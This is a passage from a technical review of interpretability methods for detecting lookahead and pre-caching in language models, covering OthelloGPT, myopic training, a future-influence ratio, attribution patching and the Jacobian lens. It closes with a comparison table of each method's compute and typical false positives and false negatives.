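Othello is a more natural case. Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer version of OthelloGPT on random legal games. At any point in a game, only some discs affect which moves are legal next. The researchers count a disc as useful if flipping its colour would change the set of legal moves.

Probes recovered the colours of useful discs better than those of useless discs at every layer, and the gap grew in deeper layers. The table shows 95% confidence intervals for the influence of each part, summed over training.

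| Part of the gradient | Useful discs | Useless discs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For useless discs, the direct influence could well be zero, but the pre-cached and shared influences are positive. This explains why the model still represents these discs, but less well than others. It may also explain why other researchers found OthelloGPT's board representation fragile, especially when two boards allow the same moves.

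The sizes of the influences, as well as their signs, matter for judging whether the model computed information for later use. For useless discs, the midpoints are 1.8 for the pre-cached part and 6.4 for the shared part, so only about a quarter of the combined influence came from later predictions that read the same hidden state. Much of the rest probably came from other moves at which the same square did matter, since the model works out the board with the same weights at every move. It would therefore be at best partly right to conclude from a useless disc in the hidden state that the model was storing it for later.

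These figures come from one training run and cover the 16 central squares at every fourth move. Rofin and colleagues describe the results for individual squares as quite noisy.

The pre-cached influence on useful discs is close to zero, yet a myopic OthelloGPT trained unstably, never matched the ordinary model and represented the board much less well. These results are compatible because influence is labelled "direct" or "pre-cached" relative to a single state. Error from move 20 that passes back through the state at move 20 counts as direct, even if it then continues through attention and changes what the model computes at move 5. Myopic training stops the error from reaching move 5. So a feature can have a purely direct origin at its own position and still depend on pre-caching at earlier positions.

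### Why the gap is so large on children's stories

For language, Rofin and colleagues trained tiny models (four layers, 128-entry hidden states) on 64-token excerpts from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The loss was 3.29 for the myopic models and 2.53 for the ordinary ones, a gap of 0.76, so myopic training cut the probability given to the correct token by about 53% on average. The gap of 0.12 that Wu and colleagues found with GPT-2 corresponds to a cut of about 11%.

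The excerpts have the same length in both experiments, so length doesn't explain this large difference. The most likely cause is the stricter rule that Rofin and colleagues use, under which a later error doesn't train the matrices that turn earlier states into keys and values. These matrices learn only from what a position reads from itself. Suppose a model has to find the name of a story's heroine twenty tokens back. Under the rule that Wu and colleagues use, it can learn to recognise names in the earlier states and extract them. Under the stricter rule, it can learn what to search for, but it can't use the later error to adjust the keys and values it searches. Part of the 0.76 therefore probably reflects a poorer ability to read earlier states, rather than earlier states that weren't prepared for later tokens.

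The models also differ. GPT-2 has twelve layers and saw 4.6 million sequences once, while the TinyStories models have four layers and saw about a million excerpts, drawn from a set of 256,000. A four-layer model has few layers left for computation after gathering information from earlier positions, so it may depend more on intermediate results stored there. The two-layer models needed pre-caching in the sine task for the same reason. The text and tokenisation differ too, so the losses aren't quite on the same scale. Training a TinyStories model under the looser rule would show how much of the gap comes from the rule.

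There is no TinyStories baseline without access to earlier positions, so we can't tell whether the myopic models kept most of the benefit of context, as myopic GPT-2 did, or only a little.

Rofin and colleagues probed both kinds of model for the ten most common parts of speech and the ten most common grammatical relations, such as subject or object. The probes did about equally well on both, despite the gap in loss. In ordinary models, the direct influence on these features was clearly larger than the pre-cached influence at every layer. The researchers conclude that a model can learn simple syntax without pre-caching.

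This is true but not very surprising, because most words have a usual part of speech. A probe can therefore do well using only the current token, as Hewitt and Liang's untrained network showed. The features that myopic training degrades must be ones that these probes didn't test.

One candidate feature is an excerpt's position in the original story. The excerpt doesn't state this, so the model has to infer it from what is happening. In the two middle layers, the pre-cached influence on this feature exceeded the direct influence. The pre-cached influence appeared fairly abruptly during training, which suggests that a circuit had formed. Rofin and colleagues take this as a sign that pre-caching serves more complex properties of a text, though their evidence is a single feature. They also say that coherent text generation requires pre-caching, but their evidence for that is the loss, which measures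 coherence only indirectly.

### What two jobs cost one state

If training shapes a state partly for later tokens, the state may be less useful for predicting the immediate next token. Monea and colleagues got a small benefit from separate states compared with their Delayed State control, which suggests such a conflict.

Another control strengthens the case for a conflict. It keeps both states available to all later positions, so it has twice the memory and could in principle ignore the half it doesn't need. It still did worse than the model with separate states at every size, by 0.008 to 0.025, so extra memory can't explain the benefit. The natural reading is that errors from distant positions interfere with a state that should be used mainly to predict the next token. Alternatively, it may be harder for attention to select among twice as many states.

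The benefit of separating the jobs also depends on their order. Monea and colleagues tried making the prediction at the original token and keeping the extra token's state for later. This arrangement still separates the jobs, but it did worse than the main design at every short-term window length they tested, and it failed badly when the window was short.

The benefit was larger on text from outside the training data, and especially on books. For the largest model, separate states beat Delayed State by 0.24 on books and by 0.03 to 0.06 on web pages, encyclopedia articles and government reports. Government reports are long too, so the result for books probably can't be explained by stored information being more useful in longer documents alone. Each of these figures comes from a single training run, so the result for books needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

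The conflict also does little harm relative to the compute needed to remove it. Removing it by adding an extra position for every token almost doubles the compute of the larger models. When Monea and colleagues compared models at equal training compute, the ordinary transformer was ahead by 0.045 at the smallest budget, and the model with extra positions overtook it only at about $2 \times 10^{20}$ operations. Below that budget, a developer gains more from a bigger ordinary model than from removing the conflict.

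Limiting the trained models to recent stored states did more damage with separate states than with Delayed State, but the gap shrank with scale. Late in a document, the damage was about 2.0 times as great at 53 million parameters and 1.3 times as great at 1.7 billion. Perhaps larger states have more room both to predict the next token and to store information for later ones.

These results support the purpose claim in general, but they can't identify which information in an ordinary state is there for later positions.

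### A ratio for finished models

For a finished model, Rofin and colleagues propose a test that needs no training. They remove one feature from the hidden state at position $i$, keep the text fixed, and compare the model's predictions with and without the feature. Let $d_j$ be the KL divergence between the two predictions of the token $x_j$. The ratio is

$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j>i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}} .$$

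A low $Q$ means that the feature mostly affects the next token, and a high $Q$ that it mostly affects later ones, through attention.

The invented numbers in the table show how much the prediction of each word changes when we remove one of two features at the newline of the "fright" couplet. One feature represents the sound "-ight", and the other represents that the next line will open with a conjunction.

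| Feature removed | and | hoped | that | dawn | would | end | the | night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "-ight" | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Conjunction | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For "-ight", the later changes add up to 0.50, so $Q = 0.50/0.01 = 50$. For the conjunction, they add up to 0.04, so $Q = 0.04/0.40 = 0.1$.

The test takes two forward-pass equivalents per text, one with the feature and one without. Testing 16,384 features on ten texts each would take about 330,000, but testing a single feature takes only twenty. The feature can be any direction in the hidden state, including one found by a probe.

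The proof that $Q$ approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence uses first-order approximations, assumes that the finished model predicts the data perfectly, and applies only near the final weights. If a feature were removed from the finished model, $Q$ would estimate whether errors on later tokens or the error on the next token would do more to restore it. The errors that originally created the feature may have been different. For example, a model might learn a feature early in training because it helps predict the next token, and only afterwards develop heads that read it from later positions.

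The shared part doesn't appear in $Q$. Shared weights sometimes place a feature where nothing uses it. Such a feature has almost no effect on any prediction, so its ratio is meaningless. Rofin and colleagues exclude features whose removal changes the predictions by less than 0.05 in total.

The ratio $Q$ also depends on how many later positions the sum includes. If we stopped after "dawn", the "-ight" feature's ratio would fall from 50 to 2. A feature for the topic of a passage can have a high ratio even if it helps the next prediction as much as it helps each later one. If removing it changed every prediction by the same amount, $Q$ would be 9 over ten tokens and 99 over a hundred. A ratio above 1 is therefore not by itself evidence of pre-caching, and ratios are comparable only if they are computed over the same number of tokens.

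### Code at both extremes in Gemma 2

Rofin and colleagues computed $Q$ for sparse-autoencoder features at layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they took varied texts in which it is highly active, removed the feature at the token where it peaks, and kept the ten tokens after that one. Their filter left 14,565 of 16,384 features.

A feature for programming terms such as class and method definitions has the highest ratio, 13,711. Most of the top ten features relate to code, but one is for software licences (1,854) and one is for colons and other punctuation (757). Code features are also common at the bottom, where one for HTML or CSS that refers to scripts and stylesheets has the lowest ratio, 0.002. Features for the article "An" (0.011) and for determiners before nouns (0.013) are also near the bottom, as one would expect of features that mainly constrain the next word. Features for ordinary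 subjects, such as poverty (0.66) or events and gatherings (0.23), tend to fall in between.

To test the pattern, they had a language model judge from each feature's description whether it concerned code, maths, syntax or text structure. The ratios of these formal features were clearly, but not dramatically, more spread out. On a natural-log scale their standard deviation was 1.63, compared with 1.23 for the rest. About two-thirds of formal features should therefore lie within a factor of 5.1 of their typical value, and about two-thirds of the others within a factor of 3.4.

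Steering experiments gave some further support. Adding high-$Q$ features to the hidden state at every position made Gemma produce more code and more punctuation than average, while adding low-$Q$ features had no such effect.

Rofin and colleagues explain the high ratios by saying that formal tasks need intermediate results, for example to track a program's structure. But predictability could produce the same pattern. In code, a nearly certain token often comes just before one that could be almost anything. Removing a feature hardly changes the prediction of the nearly certain token, so the denominator of $Q$ is tiny and the ratio is huge. The ratio is tiny in the reverse case, where the next token is open and the following ones are certain. Software licences fit this explanation well, since they are boilerplate that models see many times. Averaging makes the problem worse, because a single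 text with a near-zero denominator can dominate a feature's score. Comparing features only at positions where the model is about equally unsure of the next token would help separate the two explanations.

### Does lookahead come from pre-cached features?

If pre-caching explains lookahead, the features with high $Q$ should be the most useful for predicting later tokens. Rofin and colleagues tested this by training a linear reader on text from the Pile. The reader uses Gemma's own output layer to predict a token up to five places ahead from a hidden state. They then found the directions in the hidden state that the reader responds to most strongly, and measured how closely each feature lines up with them.

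The correlation with $Q$ was negative at every distance. The reader relied more on features that serve the next token than on those that serve later ones. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs, and write that lookahead "arises not from implicit planning" but from similarity between the features needed at different positions.

The first half of this inference is reasonably well supported. On ordinary text, most of what a linear reader can predict about the next few tokens seems to come from features with an immediate use. This result agrees with the small myopia gap in GPT-2 and comes from a normally trained model about twenty times as large.

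The inference from there to "not planning" is much weaker, because many pre-cached features aren't forecasts. Rofin and colleagues' clearest example of pre-caching is the record, in Conditioned Majority, that the preceding token was "A". During the random stretch, this record gives no information about the token three places later. It becomes useful only when a later position attends to it. A linear reader trained to predict tokens at a fixed distance would not use such a feature, however important it was to the model. The negative correlation may therefore mean only that pre-caching and lookahead are different, which is the heading Rofin and colleagues give this experiment.

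Planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense could even produce low ratios. Removing the "accountant" feature just before "an" greatly changes the very next prediction, so $Q$ may well be low. So finding that lookahead relies on low-$Q$ features isn't evidence against this kind of planning.

The reader can also miss some information. In *Future Lens*, a learned prompt recovered more later tokens than linear maps did, and some of the information that linear maps miss may be pre-cached. The reader is also trained to minimise its average error over the Pile, and using a rarely active feature does little to reduce that error. High-$Q$ features often concern particular kinds of code, so rarity alone could produce part of the negative correlation.

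Tests on ordinary text may also miss computation done for later tokens. The dependence that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured faded quickly in the grammar task but not in path-finding. They interpret the path-finding result as "deliberate allocation of capacity toward future outputs". Their measure can't establish that, since a model that needs the whole route to choose its first step would show the same dependence. But the difference between the tasks is a good reason not to assume that a result from the Pile applies to tasks that require planning.

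The newline in Gemma-3-27B would be a better test. Patching has already shown that later positions use the rhyme in that state, and the next word, often just "and", should hardly depend on the rhyme. If removing the "-ight" direction there gave a high ratio over the whole second line, and removing features such as the poem's subject gave a much lower one, the next-token error would be a poor explanation for why the rhyme is there. Shared weights could still be the origin, because the heads that copy the rhyme to the newline may have developed to fetch it at the end of the line.

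## Can gradients replace a full patching sweep?

Gradients can estimate the result of every patch in a full sweep from a handful of runs. The estimates are good when the rest of the model responds to a patch roughly linearly. They can be badly wrong when a patch replaces a whole hidden state, as it does in a search for planning sites. Gradients therefore work better for choosing which patches to run than as a substitute for running them.

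### One backward pass for the whole grid

Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching in a 2023 post of that name. As before, $D$ is the logit of "night" minus the logit of "appear", here after the fixed continuation "and hoped that dawn would end the". Let $h_i^\ell$ be a state in the clean run and $\tilde h_i^\ell$ the matching state in the corrupt run. If $D$ depended linearly on that state, a patch would change $D$ by the difference between the two states times the slope. Attribution patching uses this as an approximation:

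$$D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{clean}} \approx \left(\tilde h_i^\ell - h_i^\ell\right) \cdot \nabla_{h_i^\ell} D .$$

Each entry of the gradient $\nabla_{h_i^\ell} D$ is the rate at which $D$ changes in the clean run when the corresponding entry of the state changes.

The method is fast because a single backward pass from $D$ through the layers computes the gradient for every state. The clean run provides all the states $h_i^\ell$, and the corrupt run provides all the states $\tilde h_i^\ell$. Each layer and position then needs only a subtraction and a dot product.

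Two forward passes and one backward pass take four forward-pass equivalents, so five prompt pairs take 20. A sweep over 64 layers and 20 positions takes 6,400 patched runs for the same pairs, or 320 times as much. If the first lines differ only in their last word, 960 patched runs are enough, and the saving is a factor of 48. (The appended continuation makes the passes a little longer, but a sweep that scores fixed text needs it too.)

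Most uses of attribution patching score the next token after the prompt. A test for lookahead scores a token several steps later, in text that the researcher supplies. Since the text is fixed, the gradient can reach the newline only through attention. This gives two checks on the code that need no extra computation. The estimate must be zero at every position before the first differing word, because the two states are identical there, and zero in the final layer at the newline, because no attention head takes that state as input.

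Gradients can't capture the text route, in which a hidden state affects a later word by changing the words written before it. When a model always writes its top choice, a tiny change in a hidden state usually leaves that choice unchanged, so there is no useful gradient. A researcher can partly make up for this by also scoring earlier words in the line, such as "dawn" against a word that would suit an "-ear" rhyme, but each extra score needs another backward pass. If the estimated effect of the newline is large for both "dawn" and "night", the model may be choosing earlier words to suit the rhyme. Patching the newline's hidden state and letting the model write the line freely could confirm this.

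The same gradients can also test a probe's direction. If $u$ is a direction of length one that represents "-ight", the estimated effect of patching only that part of the state is

$$\left(u \cdot (\tilde h_i^\ell - h_i^\ell)\right)\left(u \cdot \nabla_{h_i^\ell} D\right).$$

This needs no further runs, and a value near zero is a first hint that the model doesn't use what the probe reads.

### When the estimate works and when it fails

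Suppose a hidden state has only two entries, $x$ for the strength of "-ight" and $y$ for the strength of "-ear". The clean state is $(1, 0)$ and the corrupt state is $(0, 1)$, so the corrupt state minus the clean state is $(-1, 1)$.

If the layers above compute $D = 3x - 2y + 0.5xy$, the patch lowers $D$ from 3 to −2, a change of −5. The gradient is $(3 + 0.5y,\; -2 + 0.5x)$, which is $(3, -1.5)$ at the clean state. The estimated change is $-3 - 1.5 = -4.5$, an error of 10%.

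Now suppose an attention head compares the two strengths and passes on whichever is larger, so that

$$D = 10\,\sigma\big(8(x - y)\big) - 5, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}} .$$

The patch lowers $D$ from almost 5 to almost −5, a change of about −10. But the head is saturated, meaning it already gives "-ight" nearly all its weight in the clean run, and making "-ight" slightly weaker hardly changes that. The gradient is therefore only about $(0.027, -0.027)$, and the estimated change is about −0.05, nearly 200 times too small.

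The gradient estimate can also be too large. If the clean state is $(0.5, 0.5)$, the head is evenly balanced and the slope is steepest. The estimate for a patch to $(0, 1)$ is −20, while the true change is −5, because the curve soon levels off.

Normalisation causes a failure that matters especially for hidden states. Before an attention head or an MLP reads a state, the model rescales it to a standard length. In two dimensions, the result might be

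$$D = \frac{5x}{\sqrt{x^2 + y^2}} .$$

The patch lowers $D$ from 5 to 0, but both entries of the gradient at $(1, 0)$ are zero. Increasing $x$ only lengthens the state, which the rescaling undoes, and a small increase in $y$ barely changes the rescaled value of $x$. The estimate is therefore zero for a patch that removes the whole effect. In Nanda's early experiments, attribution patching did well on the outputs of single attention heads and poorly on whole residual-stream states. A head's output is usually a small part of the state, so replacing it changes the state's direction much less than replacing the whole state does.

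When a state's effects partly cancel, a moderate error in the gradient's estimate of one can also hide the total effect. Suppose a newline state raises $D$ by 3 through one set of heads and lowers it by 2 through another, so its true effect is 1. If the gradient estimates the first part correctly but gives −3 for the second, the estimated total is zero.

### Repairs and their cost

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) designed AtP\* to deal with saturation and cancellation. For a patch to a head's query or key, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for later steps. This would remove the error in the saturated-head example. For cancellation, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's computation, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. If the negative part passes through layer 40,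 blocking the gradient there leaves the positive part.

With 64 layers, the total is about 130 equivalents per pair, or 650 for five pairs. That is still about a tenth of the full sweep, but two-thirds of the 960 patches needed for couplets that differ only in the last word. Taking absolute values also creates a new kind of false positive, because two effects that really do cancel will still score high.

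Kramár and colleagues compared the fast methods on models of up to 12 billion parameters. Plain attribution patching did clearly better than the alternatives, and AtP\* improved on it. But they mostly studied queries, keys, values and single neurons, so their results don't show that either method is accurate for whole hidden states.

Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), deals with curved responses. Instead of using the slope at the clean state alone, it averages the slope along a straight line to the corrupt state:

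$$D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{clean}} = \left(\tilde h - h\right) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla D\big(h + \alpha(\tilde h - h)\big)\, d\alpha .$$

For a single state, integrating the gradient along the path gives the exact change. In the saturated example, even five evenly spaced points give an estimate of −10.5, close to the true change of −10. But five forward and backward passes take as much compute as 15 forward passes, while running the patch directly takes one. The method saves compute only if many states share the same path.

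One way to share the gradient computation across layers is to move all the input vectors gradually from the clean prompt to the corrupt one, collecting gradients at every layer. With five steps, this takes about 17 equivalents per pair, or 85 for five pairs. The equality no longer holds, because this method moves every state at once, while a patch moves only one. Moving one layer at a time is closer to real patching, but with 64 layers and five steps it takes about 4,800 equivalents for five pairs, which is most of the compute needed for the full sweep.

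*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses the same amount of compute as attribution patching, four equivalents, but changes the rules of the backward pass. One of the new rules treats the rescaling factor as a constant, so in the normalisation example the gradient becomes $(5, 0)$ and the estimate becomes −5, which is exactly right. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, on sentences like the one about John giving a book to Mary, RelP's estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with true patching, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching.

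The plain estimates, with a correlation of 0.006, were useless for ranking those patches. A correlation of 0.956 is high enough to rank them well, although individual estimates may still be the wrong size. Both figures concern one component of one fairly small model, and the scored token was the immediate next one. A prediction several tokens later depends on more steps of attention, each of which could saturate. Ma and Rui's 620 patches in Gemma-3-27B would make a good benchmark for lookahead. Gradients for the same five pairs take the compute of 20 forward passes, and good estimates should reproduce the crossover around layer 30.

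### The Jacobian lens

Attribution patching requires a matched prompt and a later token to score, so the researcher must already have a guess about which later token the hidden states encode. The Jacobian lens can be used without either. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the lens and tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

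A Jacobian is a table of slopes, here the rate at which each entry of a final-layer state changes with each entry of an earlier state. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues average these tables over many prompts, over positions $i$, and over all positions $j$ from $i$ onwards:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\, i,\, j \ge i}\left[\frac{\partial h_j^L}{\partial h_i^\ell}\right].$$

To read a hidden state, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ and apply the model's own final normalisation and output matrix $W_U$:

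$$\text{lens}(h_i^\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\, h_i^\ell)\right).$$

The top tokens are those that the state would tend to make the model write, now or later, in an average context. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ changes nothing. (For Sonnet 4.5, they usually take the slopes at the next-to-last layer, because including the last one can make the readings noisier.)

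The lens is closely related to attribution patching. If we replace the prompt's own gradient in attribution patching with the lens's average gradient, the estimated effect of a patch on a token's logit is, apart from the normalisation, the difference between that token's lens scores in the two runs. Averaging loses whatever is specific to the prompt, but it lets us use one matrix per layer for every prompt and token.

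Fitting the matrices takes a lot of compute, because each prompt needs a backward pass for every entry of the final state. For a model with 5,376 entries, like Gemma-3-27B, ten prompts take 53,760 backward passes, or about 107,500 forward-pass equivalents on texts of 128 tokens. The default of 1,000 prompts takes a hundred times as much, but Gurnee and colleagues found that ten were enough to beat the logit lens and the tuned lens at recovering unspoken concepts. Developers need to fit the matrices only once per model, and Neuronpedia (2026), a website for interpretability tools, offers ready-made lenses for 36 models, up to Llama 70B. Reading every position of a prompt with a finished lens takes a single run.

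The second reader in *Future Lens* was also a linear map to a later state, but Pal and colleagues fitted it to predict that state, so it uses any correlation that improves the prediction. Nanda explains the difference in his contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). A regression on states about basketball also learns what later layers usually derive from basketball, whereas the Jacobian reflects only how slightly strengthening "basketball" would change the model's output. Consistent with this, Gurnee and colleagues found the Jacobian lens worse than both older lenses at predicting the model's next token, but better at recovering concepts the model used but didn't write.

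### What the lens finds in a couplet

In one of the paper's examples, a couplet begins "The soldier marched into the night,". At the start of the second line, the lens ranks "fight" highly, and Sonnet 4.5 completes the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The researchers swapped the amounts of the hidden state that lay along the lens directions for "fight" and "light", leaving the rest of the state unchanged. The model then wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight".

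The swap provides evidence that the reading can't, because it changed a word before the rhyme. "Morning" suits "light" better than "coming" does, which is the kind of fit Hanna and Ameisen's backward planning requires. Nanda finds the example persuasive for this reason.

However, it doesn't show that the newline is a planning site. Gurnee and colleagues made the swap at every token position, so the altered state that produced "morning" may have been the one at "the", immediately before "morning". The model could have chosen the rhyme only two tokens in advance. "Light" and "morning" are also related in meaning, so the "light" direction might promote "morning" without any plan to rhyme. Making the swap only at the newline would deal with the first problem. Choosing a replacement such as "right" and checking whether the new wording fits it would help with the second.

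Gurnee and colleagues provide some broader evidence on verse. They tested the three lenses on six sets of prompts, each with a known concept to recover, and one set consisted of couplets. On the couplets, the Jacobian lens did substantially better than the logit lens, and the tuned lens recovered almost nothing. This supports the claim that the word can be decoded in Claude, but the readings alone can't show how far ahead the model uses it.

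### Why a lens reading isn't evidence of lookahead by itself

The average in $J_\ell$ includes the case $j = i$, which is the effect of a state on the prediction at its own position. A high score for "night" may therefore mean only that "night" is likely to come next. This is usually true in the last few layers, where the readings of all three lenses converge on the next token.

The documentation for *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* shows how strong a state's effect on its own position can be. At the last position of a training text, this is the only effect to measure. The developers leave that position out of the average because it would add a spurious, nearly unchanged copy of the state. At all other positions, the effect on the present token is still mixed with the effects on later tokens.

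Gurnee and colleagues also tried versions that use only the present position or only later ones, and report that their main results don't depend much on the choice. Nanda reads the same comparison differently. He attributes most of the improvement over the logit lens to the later tokens, because versions restricted to a single token were only slightly better. A lens fitted only on later positions is the natural choice for studying lookahead, but it averages over all later distances, so it can't distinguish a word planned for the end of this line from one that might come up three sentences later. It would probably also rank "fright" highly at "fright", since words in ordinary text often recur.

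Some words in the readings never appear in the output. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think about citrus fruit while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" was the top reading over a range of layers when the model was partway through copying "crookedly". Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the readings include "spider", but the model writes "8". Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer to "6", so the model uses the concept without planning to write its name.

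A word may also be readable from the hidden states without affecting the output being studied. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its hidden states. The model then named a French author when asked for a famous writer in the language of the passage, but it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. "Spanish" had been equally prominent in the readings for both tasks.

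The lens can also miss information that the model uses. In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 continued text with lines of a fixed width and broke them at about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. No numbers appeared in the lens's readings, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked the model for the length. The lens may miss planned line breaks, sentence structure and other features of later text for the same reason.

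The lens is also limited by its vocabulary, because it has directions only for single tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the example of "photoperiodism", which takes several tokens and so has no direction. This matters less for couplets, since most rhyming words are single tokens. But Maar and colleagues' models seemed to anticipate a sound more than a particular word, and a sound like "-ight" isn't a word. It might appear in the lens as a weak preference for "night", "light" and "sight", with none of them ranked near the top.

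Gurnee and colleagues extend their lens to longer words with the template lens. They average the states from passages that stop just before a given word and use the average to find a direction for that word. On concepts of two to four tokens, the template lens did much better than the original. But it needs a few hundred runs per word and, like the tuned lens, sometimes already gives the final answer in early layers.

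### Independent tests

Nanda and two students fitted a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using 25 prompts. They reproduced several of the main results, but the effects were weaker than in Claude. The poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate. Nanda says their own mistakes or the model's weaker abilities could explain this.

For poetry, another plausible explanation is that the newer Qwen model has no planned rhyme at the newline for the lens to detect, if it resembles the Qwen3 models that Ma and Rui patched. Nanda's group found that after a line that might or might not be verse, the newline readings included Chinese phrases meaning "what does it mean", followed by "song" or "poem". Pushing the states away from these phrases made the model less likely to recognise the kind of text it was processing, but only when the group changed several positions at once. The newline state may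 therefore help the model recognise a poem without containing the next rhyme.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, an online post, directly tests prediction of later tokens. The lens predicted tokens one to five places ahead worse than the logit lens did, by 8 to 9 nats at every distance. A gap of 8 nats means it gave the correct token about 3,000 times less probability. Guessing evenly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives a loss of only 10.8 nats, so the lens probably did worse than that by giving high probability to wrong tokens. This suggests a problem with the fit or with how the scores are converted to probabilities. Too little data is an unlikely explanation, because the post's first fit used 30 sequences, more than Nanda's did. The result is still a useful warning that a lens that works on Claude may not work on a small model.

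*J-Space* (2026), a Hugging Face article, reports a more successful small test. For a sentence about the animal that spins webs, "spider" or "spiders" was the top reading of Gemma-3-4B in layers 22 to 24 of 34. With the logit lens, the word appeared only after layer 26. The test used a single prompt, and its author stresses that an intervention is still needed to confirm a reading. Ma and Rui's newline patches never changed the rhyme in Gemma-3-4B, so the fact that a lens works on a model doesn't show that the model plans.

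*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) combined lens directions for words of doubt and certainty, and pushing along them could make models hesitate on simple questions. *J-Comm* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sent one model's strongest lens readings to another as part of a message. This raised success on simulated household tasks from 59.7% to 62.9%, but it raised the average number of competition maths problems solved, out of 60, by only about a third of a problem. The directions evidently have some causal effect, though neither result concerns words that the model is going to write.

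Nanda expects many false positives and recommends the lens more for generating hypotheses than for checking them. That suits the study of lookahead in open-ended text, where nobody knows in advance which later word to test. Researchers can use the lens to find candidate words and attribution patching to score them.

### Screening with gradients and confirming with patches

To find planning sites in couplets, a researcher could combine the methods in four stages. The compute estimates assume a model with 64 layers, five pairs of 20-token prompts that differ only in the last word of the first line, and three positions to patch.

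1. Estimate the effect of every patch with attribution patching, using a fixed second line. This takes 20 equivalents. RelP takes the same and should handle whole hidden states better.
2. At each of the three positions, replace the states at all layers at once and measure the true effect on the same score. This takes 15 runs and guards against the failures of the gradient. If the newline has a clear effect here but not in the estimates, the researcher should patch it layer by layer, which takes another 320 runs.
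3. Patch the ten layer-and-position combinations with the highest estimates and ten more chosen at random. This takes 100 runs. If the random ones often have large effects, the screen has missed too much and the estimates aren't reliable.
4. Take the best two combinations to ten new prompt pairs and let the model write 20 second lines for each, with and without the patch. This takes about 340 equivalents, counting the words written. The new pairs matter because the best results from the first three stages will be partly luck.

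The total is about 475 equivalents, compared with roughly 70,000 for the full sweep with sampled continuations.

The researcher should decide in advance what a successful patch would change. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, did this for addition in Olmo-3-7B. Probes could read whether a column had received a carry, and Dalton patched in states from a matched problem with the opposite carry. A patch succeeded only if it changed the one digit that depended on the carry and left the others alone. None of the 64 test patches succeeded. If any change in the answer had counted, a patch that merely disrupted the computation could have passed. Dalton doesn't treat the failure as proof that the model doesn't use the carry.

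For couplets, the equivalent criterion is that the line ends in the new rhyme, still makes sense, and has earlier words that suit the new ending. Steering and lens swaps need care in small models, where Neuronpedia found it easy to make the intervention too strong. A null result at the newline is evidence against a plan only after the checks for a backup copy, because a gradient in the clean run can't detect a copy that the model uses only when another is missing.

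The table compares the methods and lists the compute each one needs, in forward-pass equivalents, for a 64-layer model and a 20-token prompt. "Per pair" means per pair of clean and corrupt prompts.

| Method | Training or fitting | Passes | What it measures | Main false positive | Main false negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | About 1,000 runs | 1 per prompt | Whether a later token is decodable | Copied information that the model doesn't use | Information in a form the probe can't read |
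| Learned prompt | Ten vectors per layer | 1 per prompt, plus a short run | Decodability, with the model as reader | Supplied words that give the answer away | Too few layers left after the transplant |
| Draft heads | Hundreds of thousands of responses | 1 per prompt | How many later tokens a reader can predict | Tokens that the text alone would predict | A head too weak for the model |
| Jacobian lens | Once per model, on 10 to 1,000 texts | 1 per prompt | Tokens that a state tends to promote, now or later | The next token, or a concept the model never writes | Plans without a single-token name |
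| Attribution patching | None | 4 per pair | Estimated effect of every patch | A steep slope that soon levels off | Saturated attention and normalisation |
| Integrated gradients (five steps on the input) | None | About 17 per pair | The same, averaged over a path | Effects of moving many states together | Effects of one state that the shared path hides |
| AtP\* | None | About 130 per pair | The same, corrected for saturation and cancellation | Effects that really do cancel | Large changes to whole states |
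| Steering vector | About 1,000 runs | 1 per prompt, plus writing | Whether a push can redirect later text | A push stronger than anything the model produces itself | The wrong layer or direction |
| Single patch | None | 3 per pair | Whether one state changes a later token | Other content in the donor state | A backup copy elsewhere |
| Full patching sweep | None | About 1,280 per pair | The true effect at every layer and position | The luckiest of many results | A backup copy elsewhere |
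| Ratio $Q$ | A feature direction | 2 per text | Effect on later tokens relative to the next one | A next token that is already certain | A feature that serves both |
| Myopic training | Two training runs | None | Whether good predictions need pre-caching | A model that hasn't learned to read earlier states | Rare features lost in the average |
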